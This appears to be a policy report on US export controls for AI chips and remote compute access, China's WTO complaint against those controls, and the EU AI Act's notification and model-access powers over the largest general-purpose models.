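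Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States do not need this licence. Stan says the exclusion depends on monthly reports, which Morrison Foerster says the exporter or other supplier must file. Suppose Microsoft and a Malaysian cloud company each order 10,000 B200s for data centres near Johor to serve local banks. The Malaysian company's supplier has to apply for a licence and wait, while Microsoft's supplier can ship the chips and report them. Either company would need a licence under the data-centre control if it later rented 1,000 of the chips to Alibaba.

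Garekar describes the result as a two-tier system that favours American cloud companies. The bureau can defend this by pointing to its greater power over companies based in the United States, and the reports will give it regular information about where their chips go. But the exclusion depends on nationality, not on security measures or past conduct, so a Malaysian company cannot qualify however well it screens its customers. The Diffusion Rule had at least given companies from most countries a way to qualify as validated operators. The exclusion could also face the same objections under WTO rules as other selective export controls.

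### How governments responded

Within hours, Singapore's ministries said that they were studying the rule and talking to affected companies, and that they did not condone the use of Singapore to evade other countries' laws. They were also exploring with American officials how to give Singaporean companies "trusted access", which suggests they hope to negotiate better terms than the published rule offers.

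Thailand was the most accommodating in public. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the government was prepared, did not want the country to become a transit point for chips going to China, and would scrutinise data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the effects on investment. Malaysia had announced customs checks on 13 November, three days before the rule became public, to find out whether anyone had re-exported chips from the country. Brazil has made no widely reported response.

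China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally on remote access, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The United States went further on 23 November, adding Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named parties. By early December, the ministry did not appear to have announced any specific countermeasure against the rule.

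### Lost business, substitution and retaliation

The rule has been in force for less than three weeks, so most claims about its effects are still predictions. Garekar warns that it could end Southeast Asia's data-centre boom. The size of the known deals shows that Chinese demand matters to the region, but operators will lose the most where they cannot find other tenants. Operators were uncertain. Serene Nah, Asia-Pacific head of the American data-centre company Digital Realty, pointed out that the rule was still interim.

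The country licences make it harder for local companies to buy chips, so some Malaysian and Thai customers may turn to Amazon or Microsoft instead. The host countries would then lose business to American companies, and that would make it harder to present the rule to them purely as a security measure.

Huang and others who oppose tighter controls argue that such controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. A company that can no longer rent B200s in Japan does have more reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers, but those chipmakers are already short of advanced production capacity, so extra demand will not quickly produce many more chips. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to get advanced processors made, because it tightens the checks that foreign chip factories and packaging companies must carry out first. A switch to Chinese chips is therefore a more serious risk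 over several years than over the next few months.

The evidence for retaliation is stronger. On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States expanded its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in electronics and weapons. In late September 2025, the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by companies already on it. On 9 October, China announced rare-earth controls that covered even some foreign-made goods containing 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value. In November, each side suspended its new measure for a year.

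In the 2025 dispute, China's threat helped to secure the suspension of an American control that, like the new rule, applied to subsidiaries based on who owned them. China had also copied the American practice of claiming authority over foreign goods that contain the claiming country's materials. Tariffs were part of the same dispute, so it is difficult to say how much the chip measures alone caused, but an American official planning the next control would have to take the risk of retaliation seriously.

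China can also put pressure on data centres directly. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations from helping to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese companies, and lets the affected companies sue. A Singapore operator that ends Tencent's contract to comply with the American rule could be sued in a Chinese court. If it keeps the contract without a licence, it may be unable to buy more American chips.

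The last predicted harm is lost intelligence, which Egan and Heim cited in arguing against a ban on renting chips. If Chinese developers move from rented chips to smuggled or Chinese ones, the United States will know less about what they are doing. But it had no routine access to a Japanese or Indonesian provider's records before the rule, so it would mostly lose information it could have obtained, not information it was already receiving. It may even learn more than before from licence applications and monthly reports. That depends on the bureau granting some licences, because companies that expect a refusal have little reason to apply.

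### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how two policies would affect China's access to computing power. Under a "transactional" approach, the United States lets Chinese companies rent American chips remotely but directs them to the large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, it ends remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales to China. The table shows the estimated ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese companies.

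| Year | Transactional approach | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 times | 12 times |
| 2030, if China struggles to expand chip production | 5 times | 17 times |
| 2030, if China succeeds | 3 times | 5 times |

Rhodium calculates that strict enforcement would widen the 2027 gap between American and Chinese computing power from 6 times to 12. If the American total stayed the same, Chinese companies would lose about half the computing power they would otherwise have that year, which is the share they would get from remote access, smuggling and licensed H200s. The estimate covers all three together, so it does not isolate the effect of the November rule.

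By 2030, Chinese chip production matters at least as much as American policy. If controls do not affect that production, strict enforcement leaves the United States with a larger lead whether or not China succeeds in expanding it. But if Huang is right that China succeeds only because strict controls force it to expand, the American lead in 2030 is 5 times under both policies, because China struggles under the transactional approach and succeeds under strict enforcement. Strict enforcement would then have given the United States a larger lead in 2027 but no advantage by 2030, while losing it several years of sales and strengthening the Chinese chip industry.

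The value of the earlier lead depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Rhodium says that models cannot yet build their successors without human help but may soon be able to. Anthropic and many supporters of controls think this could happen within months and give the leader a decisive advantage, which would make 2027 the critical year. They also argue that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows down too. Huang's side sees self-improvement as a gradual continuation of current progress. On that view, it makes more sense to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, which would give the United States leverage later. This argument is weaker if China is determined to become self-reliant anyway, and Rhodium expects it to keep pursuing self-reliance.

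The November rule allows case-by-case licences, so the bureau could approve rentals from American cloud companies and reject those from everyone else, or it could reject nearly all of them. Rhodium thinks an inconsistent mix of the two is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifts in who has influence in the White House will keep the administration from committing fully to either. It also argues that neither policy makes sense unless the United States stops chip smuggling and unregulated remote access.

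### Why the rule might work

The best argument for the rule is that customers cannot easily avoid it by changing countries. The 2024 proposal applied to American cloud companies, so a customer could in principle have moved to a foreign one. The new control applies to the chips wherever they are, so a Chinese company that leaves Indonesia for Kazakhstan will face the same threshold. To avoid it, the company needs chips outside American jurisdiction, a supplier willing to break the rules, or several small, unconnected contracts. All of these are more expensive or less useful than one large modern cluster.

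The rule is also better targeted than the Diffusion Rule. It does not cap a country's total supply or divide the EU's members into different groups, and most companies in Europe can buy chips without a licence if they do not serve large Chinese customers. The operator of a European data centre with Chinese customers will still have to find out who owns those customers, which may involve collecting personal data about shareholders. But the headquarters test mostly concerns companies, so it raises fewer privacy problems than the 2024 proposal's search for individual beneficial owners.

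Enforcement is more doubtful. The bureau must find out, for example, whether a company in Johor is secretly renting 500 B200s to a Chinese customer through two intermediaries. Exporters may notice suspicious orders, and the operator's records would show the use, but American officials have no general right to inspect a Malaysian data centre. The bureau has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under its export rules. These threats may encourage governments to investigate, and Thailand promised closer scrutiny only a day after the announcement. But Malaysia's checks began before the announcement, and Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's subsidiary earlier in the year as part of an inquiry the FBI requested.

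The United States therefore needs help from the countries whose companies are subject to its licensing requirements. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations in server purchases, in a case involving the American supplier Super Micro. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says it repeatedly asked the US Department of Justice and the FBI for assistance but got little help.

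## China's WTO complaint against US chip controls

On 12 December 2022, two months after the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, the Chinese government filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The dispute, DS615, has never reached a panel, the group of independent experts who judge a WTO case. Its legal questions matter beyond China because the same agreements apply to the licences that the United States introduced for five other countries in November 2026, and to any controls that several governments adopt together.

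### The complaint and the American answer

China began with a request for consultations, the compulsory first stage of a WTO dispute. The request, *United States – Measures on Certain Semiconductor and Other Products* (WTO, 2022), challenges the 2018 statute on export controls, the export regulations and the rule of October 2022. It objects to five things in particular:

- licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, which American officials presumed they would refuse
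- the foreign direct product rules, which extended those licences to goods made abroad, with a stricter version for 28 Chinese entities
- controls on any American item for use in Chinese supercomputers or advanced chip factories
- limits on American people and companies supporting advanced chipmaking in China, even when the goods involved are not American
- the way the United States introduced the controls, since it told some companies, including NVIDIA, about new licence requirements weeks before it published the rule

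China argued that the real aim of the controls was commercial. It pointed out that the American control list has about 2,800 items, about 1,000 more than the internationally agreed lists. It also quoted the 2018 statute, which makes American leadership in science and manufacturing a goal of export policy. Finally, it quoted a speech in which Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, called for as large a lead as possible in certain technologies.

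China bases its main claims on the GATT's limits on export licences (Article XI) and its most-favoured-nation duty (Article I). It also makes claims about prompt publication and impartial administration, investment, patents, and services.

TechNode's *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022) reports that a spokesman for the US Trade Representative replied that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for national security issues. The United States agreed to hold consultations in January 2023, but maintained that WTO panels could not review such issues. It rejected Russia's request to join the talks but accepted Taiwan's, noting in its letter of acceptance that Taiwan's chip industry earned 26% of global semiconductor revenue in 2021.

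If consultations don't settle a dispute within 60 days, the complainant can ask for a panel, and the other side can block only the first request. China could therefore have had a panel in 2023, but it revised or extended its complaint three times instead, most recently in January 2025 after another round of American controls. The US Trade Representative's page, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, listed the case as pending in January 2026. China does not appear to have requested a panel since then.

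China's reasons for waiting are unclear. A defeat would give the American controls legal approval, while a victory might limit China's own freedom to restrict exports of gallium and rare earths on security grounds.

### Whether a licence is an export restriction

Panels have strictly interpreted Article XI's ban on restrictions made through "export licences or other measures". In 1988, a panel found that Japan had breached Article XI by taking up to three months to issue export licences for semiconductors. In 1999, a panel in a case against India concluded that an import licence is a restriction if officials have discretion to refuse it. Under either ruling, a licence that officials expect to refuse is a restriction.

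*Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) is less certain. The United States could argue that Article XI was meant to replace quotas with tariffs, and that "export licences" therefore means licences that share out a quota. It could also cite a case about Chinese raw materials, where the panel accepted that a licence may be lawful if it only carries out a restriction that an exception allows and gives officials no undefined discretion. The Article XI claim would then depend on the security exception.

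Jaffe also cites evidence for the other side. WTO members have agreed to notify one another of all quantitative restrictions, including non-automatic licences, and to name the provision that justifies each one. The WTO's guide to this duty lists the security exception among the possible justifications. This suggests that Article XI covers security licences, because they would otherwise need no justification.

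The American argument about quotas has also weakened since January 2026, when the United States agreed to consider licences for NVIDIA's H200 but capped shipments to China at half of American supply. The licences enforce that cap, which is a limit on quantity. China would probably win on Article XI unless the security exception applied.

The foreign direct product rules also cover chips from Taiwan that may never enter American territory, and no panel appears to have settled whether Article XI applies to such restrictions. The article covers a member's restrictions on the export of "any product destined for the territory of any other" member, and it does not require the product to leave from the restricting member's own territory. The United States could answer that trade agreements govern what each country does at its own border.

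### Different treatment for different countries

Under Article I, if a member gives one country an advantage in its "rules and formalities" for exporting, it must extend that advantage "immediately and unconditionally" to like products destined for every other member. The US controls look like an obvious breach, because a German bank can usually buy a B200 without an American licence and a Chinese bank cannot. China would not have to identify a lost sale, because WTO law presumes that a breach causes harm and lets members challenge a policy itself, not only a particular application of it.

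Jaffe nevertheless doubts that a panel would accept the claim, mainly because none ever has. The nearest precedent is from 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained about American export licences that discriminated against Eastern Europe. Pakistan and Cuba argued that the security exception overrode Article I, and the members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1 without deciding whether the licences breached Article I. South Korea made a similar claim in 2019 about Japanese controls on chipmaking chemicals, but withdrew it in 2023 before any ruling.

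This history is weak evidence against China. The delegates in 1949 never answered the question about Article I, because they thought the exception made an answer unnecessary. A panel that reached the question today would find that the text clearly favours China and that no earlier ruling contradicts that reading.

The five countries that need licences under the November 2026 rule could make the same claim. In one respect their case would be stronger than China's, because the United States does not regard them as military rivals, so it would have to defend the licences by arguing that chips sent to Singapore might end up with the Chinese armed forces.

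### Who decides whether the security exception applies

Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided that the action fits one of three descriptions:

- It relates to nuclear materials.
- It relates to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment".
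- The member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The United States has argued for decades that the words "which it considers" apply to the whole provision, so that each member judges for itself whether the exception covers its measure. The first panel to interpret the article rejected this reading. In that case, Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and Russia replied that the panel had no power to review a security measure.

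The panel in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (WTO, 2019) held that a member may judge what is necessary for its security, but that a panel must decide whether the measure fits one of the three descriptions listed in the security exception. The list would have no purpose if the member could decide that too. The panel also relied on the drafting history, including the American delegate's statement in 1947 that the exception should not be so broad that governments could use it for measures "which really have a commercial purpose".

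Members must act in good faith even on matters left to their own judgment. *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a blog post on the ruling, quotes the test that the measures must not be "implausible as measures protective of these interests". Russia passed both tests, and Ukraine lost.

Panels have followed the same approach in three later sets of rulings.

| Dispute and year | Measure | Did the exception apply? | What happened to the ruling |
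|---|---|---|---|
| Russia – Traffic in Transit, 2019 | Bans on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia | Yes | WTO members adopted it |
| Saudi Arabia – IPRs, 2020 | Failure to protect a Qatari broadcaster's rights | Partly | Saudi Arabia appealed, and the two sides later ended the dispute |
| US – Steel and Aluminum, 2022 | Tariffs on imported metal | No | The United States appealed |
| US – Origin Marking, 2022 | Duty to label goods from Hong Kong as Chinese | No | The United States appealed |

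Only the first of these rulings is final. WTO panels are not strictly bound by earlier decisions, but a panel in DS615 would need a good reason to abandon a reading that every panel so far has shared. It would probably also decide whether the controls breached Articles I and XI before it considered the exception, as the later panels did. The panel in the Russian case began with the exception.

### Good faith

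The United States should have little trouble naming an essential security interest, since no panel has yet rejected one. American officials have said the chip controls are meant to slow China's military modernisation and weapons programmes and to limit its ability to violate human rights. Keeping advanced chips out of China is a plausible way to pursue those aims.

Governments can fail this test. Saudi Arabia had cut off contact with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism. The panel accepted that this could justify making it hard for a Qatari company to hire Saudi lawyers, but it did not see how refusing to prosecute a Saudi broadcaster for large-scale piracy helped protect against terrorism.

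China's best evidence that the controls serve an economic purpose is American talk of economic leadership. Its case is also helped by President Trump's announcement in December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of the H200 chip to China and take 25% of the proceeds, which is hard to reconcile with the view that those sales endanger national security. But the controls would probably still pass the test, because they only have to be a plausible way to protect security, even if they also serve another purpose.

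### Whether relations with China are an emergency

The panel in the Russian case described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. It excluded political and economic disagreements unless they raise defence, military or public order interests. The panel in the Hong Kong labelling case required a situation "of the utmost gravity" that amounts to a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations, and found that American concern over human rights in Hong Kong did not meet this standard. The steel panels found that excess production and concerns about the supply of metal for defence did not meet the requirement for an emergency either.

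The United States could cite tension over Taiwan as the emergency its defence requires. In August 2022, two months before the first chip controls, China held large military exercises around the island, and a panel could reasonably call that heightened tension. But the controls have lasted more than four years, and in that time the United States and China have kept their embassies open, traded heavily and held meetings between their presidents. An emergency can legally exist without a war, but licensed sales of H200 chips to China make this one harder to argue. Jaffe considers the emergency requirement the hardest part of the American defence.

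### Whether AI chips supply a military establishment

The provision on military supply suits the controls better. The panel in the labelling case noted that the provisions on arms and nuclear materials do not depend on how grave the situation is. The United States would have to prove only a genuine connection between its controls and trade that supplies a military, not the existence of a crisis.

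(The nuclear provision is less promising. Supercomputers can simulate nuclear explosions, but the provision covers measures relating to nuclear materials, and a chip is not one.)

The difficulty is that AI chips are dual-use, meaning they have civilian and military applications. Suppose an online shop in Hangzhou orders 1,000 H100s to recommend clothes to its customers. A panel that looked at the purpose of that purchase would find that nobody is supplying a military establishment. The United States would reply that "indirectly" covers chips that may later be resold to the armed forces or used by them remotely, and that officials cannot track every chip after delivery.

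Czechoslovakia made the narrower argument in 1949, when the United States was restricting goods that might add to another country's military potential. It objected that practically anything could do so, and that a "military establishment" was something much more specific. Czechoslovakia lost the vote, but the members gave no reasons that a modern panel could apply.

Jaffe relies on a test proposed by the legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda, which depends on how likely the item is to reach a military, how sensitive its military uses are, and whether there is military tension involving the country that imposes the control. Chips built to military specifications would qualify easily, but ordinary commercial chips would qualify only with evidence that armed forces were obtaining them. As evidence, Jaffe cites a 2024 Reuters report that the Chinese military had acquired NVIDIA chips despite the controls,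 and concludes that the provision probably covers such chips.

That evidence supports controls on military buyers and on companies likely to supply them. It is weaker support for a presumption of refusal for every company in China, because most of the trade this stops would be civilian. The H200 policy, which screens for military users, makes the controls easier to justify under the exception. But it also suggests that the American government believes it can separate civilian customers from military ones, and China would cite this against the broader controls.

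The United States might have stronger evidence that it does not want to disclose. Article XXI lets a member withhold information when it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, so a panel could not order the United States to produce intelligence reports. If it withheld them, it would have to persuade the panel with public evidence.

Jaffe calls the dispute as a whole a close call and rates the American defence between a close call and likely to succeed. That seems right for the licences on chips sold to China. A control becomes harder to defend the further it extends from military users.

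### The American proposals to end review

The United States wants to stop WTO panels from judging whether a member's use of the security exception is justified. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*, a blog post from early 2026, quotes a proposal for an "authoritative interpretation", a decision by WTO members on what their agreements mean. Each member would decide for itself whether its measure was necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances existed. If a member invoked the exception, a panel would only record that it had done so.

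The United States defends this position partly on practical grounds. It argues that no government will withdraw a measure it considers essential to its security because trade experts disagree, so litigation achieves nothing and draws the WTO into political conflicts. One objection is that any member could then put any trade barrier beyond review by calling it a security measure. The panel in the Russian case thought this would make a member's obligations depend on its "unilateral will". The American position would also protect China's restrictions on minerals as fully as American restrictions on chips.

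The Biden administration made a similar proposal in December 2024 but offered affected countries more in return. They could have brought a "non-violation" claim, which lets a country seek compensation for lost trade benefits without showing that the other side broke a rule. China might then have received better access to the American market for some other product while the chip controls stayed in place. The post asks whether the Trump administration still supports this option.

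Three-quarters of WTO members, or 125 of the current 166, must support an authoritative interpretation. Members show little sign of agreeing. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that a two-day meeting in October 2026 produced no decisions on reform.

### Renting chips under the services agreement

No panel has ruled on how the GATS, the WTO's agreement on services, applies to export controls on computing. China's complaint includes only one services claim. It alleges, under Article VI of the GATS, that the United States does not reasonably and impartially administer its limits on Americans working for Chinese chip factories.

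If the United States banned American cloud companies from renting chips in Virginia to Chinese companies, China could not rely on a general ban on export restrictions, because the GATS has no equivalent of Article XI of the GATT. The GATS duties on market access, national treatment and most-favoured-nation treatment would probably not help China either, because they protect foreign suppliers and the Chinese companies would only be customers. Article VI has broader wording, which may be why China chose it, but it covers how a government administers a measure and would not by itself make the ban unlawful.

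A Malaysian cloud company has a better argument against the remote-access rule of November 2026. It is a supplier from another WTO member, and it trades in services across a border when it rents chips to a customer in Shanghai. The GATS covers measures "affecting" such trade, and WTO judges have interpreted that word broadly enough to include some rules about goods. If the United States treats Malaysian suppliers worse than Japanese ones, Malaysia could argue that this breaches the most-favoured-nation duty.

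The United States would answer that the GATS governs how a country treats foreign suppliers in its own market, and that trade between Malaysia and China is neither in that market nor with the United States. The GATS definition of trade in services does not contain that limit, but applying the agreement to trade between two other countries would be a large step for a panel. A GATS claim would also cover only part of the Malaysian company's business. When the company rents chips in Johor to a bank in Kuala Lumpur, the trade is domestic and the GATS does not protect it.

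Claims about national treatment or market access would also depend on whether a member's promises from the 1990s cover cloud rental. Most members wrote them using a United Nations classification that predates the modern cloud. Its heading for computer and related services includes data processing and "time-sharing", in which a customer buys time on someone else's computer, which fairly describes renting chips in a data centre. Renting a whole machine and running everything on it might instead count as leasing equipment, which has a different heading, but most cloud rental includes networking, maintenance and software that make it look more like data processing.

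The GATS has its own security exception, with nearly the same wording. It refers to services that directly or indirectly provision a military establishment, so a dispute over remote access would raise the same problem as the shop in Hangzhou. Evidence might be easier to obtain, though, because a cloud provider can continue to see who is using its chips, whereas a seller eventually loses track of the chips it has sold.

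### Reports compared with licences

A duty to report is much easier to defend than a licence or a ban because it lets the trade continue. The table applies Articles XI and I to five ways of controlling exports of the same chip. Panels have not tested most of these cases, so the answers are estimates.

| Measure | Does it restrict exports? | Does it discriminate? | Would it need the security exception? |
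|---|---|---|---|
| Licences presumed refused for one country | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Case-by-case licences for every country | Yes | Depends on the decisions | Yes |
| Automatic licences for every country, issued quickly | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| Reports on exports to every country | No, unless very burdensome | No | No |
| Reports on exports to some countries only | Probably not | Yes | Probably |

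Delay and paperwork can turn a formality into a restriction, as Japan's three-month wait for licences did. A report due after shipment avoids that problem, but if the seller must file the report and officials must approve it before the chip can leave, it is effectively a licence.

The United States requires monthly reports on chip shipments to American-owned data centres in Southeast Asia. This requirement would be easy to justify on its own, but it is harder to defend as part of a system in which Malaysian companies need a licence for the same chips.

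A similar difference applies to services. An American provider that has to report a foreign customer's training run can still serve that customer, and the customer has few rights under the GATS. Trade law would therefore have been a small obstacle to the 2024 American reporting proposal compared with European data protection law. If a government also required reports from foreign providers that serve its market, it would have to apply the same threshold and deadlines to them as to its own companies, at least where it had promised national treatment.

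### Why a victory might change little

A WTO ruling becomes binding when the members adopt it, which they cannot do while an appeal is pending. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, whose seven seats have all been empty for years because the United States blocks new appointments. A government that loses can therefore keep the ruling from ever taking effect by filing an appeal that nobody will hear. The United States did this in January 2023 after losing the disputes over steel and over Hong Kong labels.

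At a meeting on 24 November 2026, 132 WTO members proposed for the 102nd time to fill the vacancies on the Appellate Body. The United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The US accuses the Appellate Body of inventing obligations that members never accepted, and says it has identified 56 examples between 2000 and 2019.

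China's case against the Inflation Reduction Act, an American law that subsidises clean energy, shows that winning a WTO dispute can achieve little. China complained in March 2024 about tax credits that favour American-made products, and USTR's *Certain Tax Credits Under the Inflation Reduction Act* lists 24 other members that joined as third parties. A panel ruled in China's favour in 2026. The breach was easier to establish than in DS615 because the dispute was about ordinary industrial subsidies, but even a ruling like this can be kept from becoming binding by an appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members.

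China cannot get the WTO's permission to retaliate without a binding ruling, but it has retaliated anyway. Its restrictions on rare earths helped to secure the suspension of an American export control in November 2025, after almost three years of WTO consultations had achieved less. In June 2026, the Chinese commerce ministry was still asking the United States to correct its "wrong practices" (Xinhua, 2026, *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains*).

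### What trade law still does

WTO panels still issue rulings, and some governments take them seriously. Xinhua's *China welcomes WTO ruling against Türkiye's vehicle restrictions* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a panel found that Türkiye's extra tariffs and import licences for Chinese electric vehicles broke WTO rules. The two countries asked the other members to postpone a decision on the report until 17 December so that they could keep negotiating instead of going straight to an appeal. The ruling strengthens China's position in those talks.

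A complaint can also be useful without a ruling. South Korea kept its case against Japan's controls on chipmaking chemicals open for more than three years, and withdrew it in March 2023 as Japan agreed to lift the controls. Japan probably agreed mainly because political relations had improved, but the complaint meant South Korea could offer to withdraw it in exchange.

Some members have also set up a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Participants agree in advance to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators, whose decisions are binding. They include China, the European Union, Japan and Singapore, but not the United States.

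This leaves America's partners more exposed to WTO rulings than the United States is. When China filed its complaint, the United States was urging Japan and the Netherlands to adopt similar controls, and both did so in 2023. China could challenge the Dutch licensing requirements for chipmaking machines before a panel, defend a victory before the arbitrators and obtain a final ruling against the European Union, but it has no way to obtain a final ruling against the American controls that the Dutch requirements were meant to support.

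## The EU AI Act's notification and access powers over the largest models

The EU's AI Act sets conditions for selling in Europe, whereas American chip controls restrict what companies may export. A company that puts a very large general-purpose model on the EU market must notify the European Commission, keep detailed records and give officials access to the model if they demand it, wherever it trained the model. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Many of these companies are American, and the US government regards the EU's digital rules as trade barriers.

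### What the threshold triggers

Article 51 of the Act creates a category of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission must adjust the threshold as technology changes, but it was still 10^25 when enforcement began.

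The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A developer that uses 9 × 10^24 operations on its main training run and 2 × 10^24 on generating data for it has therefore passed the threshold. A developer can calculate the total from its chip use or estimate it from the size of the model and the amount of training data, using the methods in an annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025).

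The notification duty covers the developer's total compute, even when several cloud companies share the training run. But the Act does not require cloud companies to report training runs, so the Commission has no second set of figures to compare with the developer's.

The European Parliament and Council amended the Act days before enforcement began, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission's consolidated text, which marks the amendments, shows none in the articles on the threshold, notification, information requests and evaluations. The main change for large developers is that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, now has sole oversight of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*).

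### A Californian developer's run

Suppose a developer in California confirms on 1 February 2027 that it will rent 40,000 H100s for 90 days from 1 March, to train a model it plans to sell in Europe. At 34% utilisation, the run will pass 10^25 operations on its ninth day and end at about 1.05 × 10^26.

Article 52 gives the company two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from when the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". Recital 112 states that developers plan training and allocate computing power in advance. The company should therefore count from 1 February and send its notice by mid-February, before training starts. If it waited until the run passed the threshold on 9 March, its chip booking would be evidence that it had known earlier.

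The notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold, which in practice means giving an estimate of the compute. The company can also argue in the notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what else the company has to prepare.

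| Item | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of passing 10^25 operations | Within two weeks | Commission |
| Technical documentation: architecture, training process, data, compute and energy use | Kept up to date and supplied on request | AI Office |
| Guide to the model's abilities and limits | Supplied without waiting for a request | Companies building products on the model |
| Summary of training data | Published | Anyone |
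| Reports on serious incidents | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The company also has to test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft, and appoint a representative in the EU before it starts selling. Most of the relevant developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission accepts as a way of showing compliance. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model's risks.

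These duties apply only if the company puts the model on the EU market. The Commission counts some internal use as doing so, for example if the company needs the model to provide a service to others. A developer that keeps its strongest model in California and uses it only for research probably does not have to notify the Commission, however much compute it used.

### Filing in California as well

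California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest duties cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations therefore falls only under the European rules, while the model in the example falls under the American rules as well. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a developer at the frontier will pass the American threshold about 17 months after the European one.

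California, unlike the EU, does not require a notice when a training run passes its threshold, but both later require the company to describe how it manages serious risks and to report on each new model. California requires the company to publish these documents, with trade secrets redacted, while the AI Office receives fuller versions in confidence, so the company will probably have to write two versions of each.

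European and Californian rules differ more on incident reporting. Under the European code of practice, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights. California's SB 53 generally allows 15 days, and its definition of a reportable incident covers stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. SB 53 lets the state accept reports made under a comparable federal law instead of its own, but has no such arrangement for reports to the EU.

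### What officials can demand

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the Commission's explanation of its enforcement powers. If these are not enough, Article 91 lets the Commission request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the system, because the office cannot judge a developer without reliable information about its models.

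Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the provider's documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the board that represents the member states. The Commission can then demand access to the model, including its source code, although some trade agreements restrict such demands.

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for access to a model's weights and the machines that run it, and for every level of access that the company gives its own employees. They may also inspect and change the model's internal state during a test. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also restrict or recall the model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach and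 a risk of serious damage.

The Commission may require the company to switch off logging of what the officials do. This makes the test more reliable, since a company that could see the questions might train its model to answer them. But it also removes the company's best way to find out whether an official or outside expert copied something.

A demand for access could also conflict with American export controls. If the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models had lasted into August, the company could not have given European officials access to them without permission from the US government.

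### Who may read the developer's secrets

Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it. For the largest models, AI Office staff and any independent experts the Commission appoints would see this data. National authorities can ask the AI Office to obtain information they need for their own work.

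The European Commission says members of the scientific panel have signed confidentiality declarations. Before appointing an expert to test a model, the Commission checks the expert's security arrangements and any contracts the expert has had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

People working for a competitor could also see the company's papers. If the Commission used the papers in a case against another developer, that developer's outside lawyers and technical advisers could usually read the full versions, provided they agreed not to show them to their client. In exceptional cases, the Commission may withhold a document if the likely harm from disclosing it outweighs its importance to the defence.

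Commentators disagree about whether the Act protects secrecy too much or too little. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 lets companies use trade secrecy to obstruct scrutiny, and proposes giving regulators confidential but enforceable access. Google warned in July 2025 that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe. Margoni and King (2026) examine how to reconcile the Act's tiers of disclosure with trade secret protection.

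The Oxford criticism seems stronger for outside researchers than for the AI Office. Article 78 restricts what officials do with secrets. It does not let a company refuse to hand them over, although the company could argue that a request goes beyond what is strictly necessary. The 2026 regulation lets the Commission make companies justify secrecy claims document by document during formal proceedings. If a company fails to, the Commission can treat the material as not confidential.

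### Sharing with other governments, and leaks

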